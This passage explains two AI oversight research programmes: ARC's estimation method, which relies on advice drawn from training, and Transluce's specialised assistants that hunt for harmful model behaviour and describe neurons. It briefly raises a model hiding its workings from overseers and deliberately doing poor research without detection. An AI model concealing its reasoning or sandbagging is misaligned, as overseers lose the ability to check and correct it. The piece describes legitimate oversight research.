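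The estimator must never assume that behaviour it hasn't examined resembles behaviour it has. ARC illustrates this with the numbers below $2^{30}$, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if odd, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1, for a total of 40. Ordinary sampling divides 40 by 1,000 and estimates an average of 0.04. ARC's estimator starts by assuming that the scores average zero and are unrelated. Under that assumption, the 1,000 results are no evidence about the other numbers, so the estimator counts the others as zero and divides 40 by $2^{30}$, which gives about 0.00000004.

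Such an estimate can be badly wrong if its starting assumptions are wrong. ARC responds that any such failure must have a structural reason, which someone could supply as advice. For certain simple networks with random weights, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure that random ones lack.

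AlphaZero shows what the advice might look like. A short program can reproduce its weights, but only by repeating the whole training. ARC suggests adding a longer program that produces the weights faster, then an even longer and faster one, and so on. Each program would store more of the computation than the last, so the estimator would have less to compute.

The advice may have to come from the training run. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If a model's workings could be hidden in its weights this way, an overseer who began after training could not feasibly uncover them.

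ARC's method still needs information from outside the model. Analyzing a model's weights can't show how often people ask it for help with homework, so ARC would learn this from samples. It considers this safe because the questions people ask, unlike a model's weights, haven't been optimized to look good to an overseer. The programme is at an early stage, and ARC says it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice.

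Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of the research organisation Transluce, has a more immediately practical plan to train specialised AI assistants that are better than people at overseeing other AI systems, even if they are ordinary at everything else. Many oversight tasks take a lot of searching but produce results that are easy to check. For instance, it may be hard to find a question that makes a model encourage self-harm, but anyone can check the model's answer by reading it. Another model can therefore score the assistant's attempts automatically, so the assistant can train on a huge number of them.

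Transluce has used this approach to search for harmful behaviour. It also trained an assistant to describe what makes a neuron respond, scoring each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. The assistant was built from a model with 8 billion parameters and outperformed GPT-4 at this task, though GPT-4 is probably at least ten times larger. Steinhardt takes this as evidence that an overseer can improve without matching the general ability of the model it oversees.

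When one of Steinhardt's assistants finds an example of harmful behaviour, it is easy to confirm, but a failed search doesn't show that the model is safe. His approach also has trouble with tasks where even experts can't check the result, such as recognising that a model has deliberately done poor research. ARC wants an estimate that covers failures nobody has seen, but doesn't know how to produce one for a large trained model. An outsider can start using Steinhardt's tools with a finished model, whereas ARC's plan would require the developer to let the overseer watch the training.
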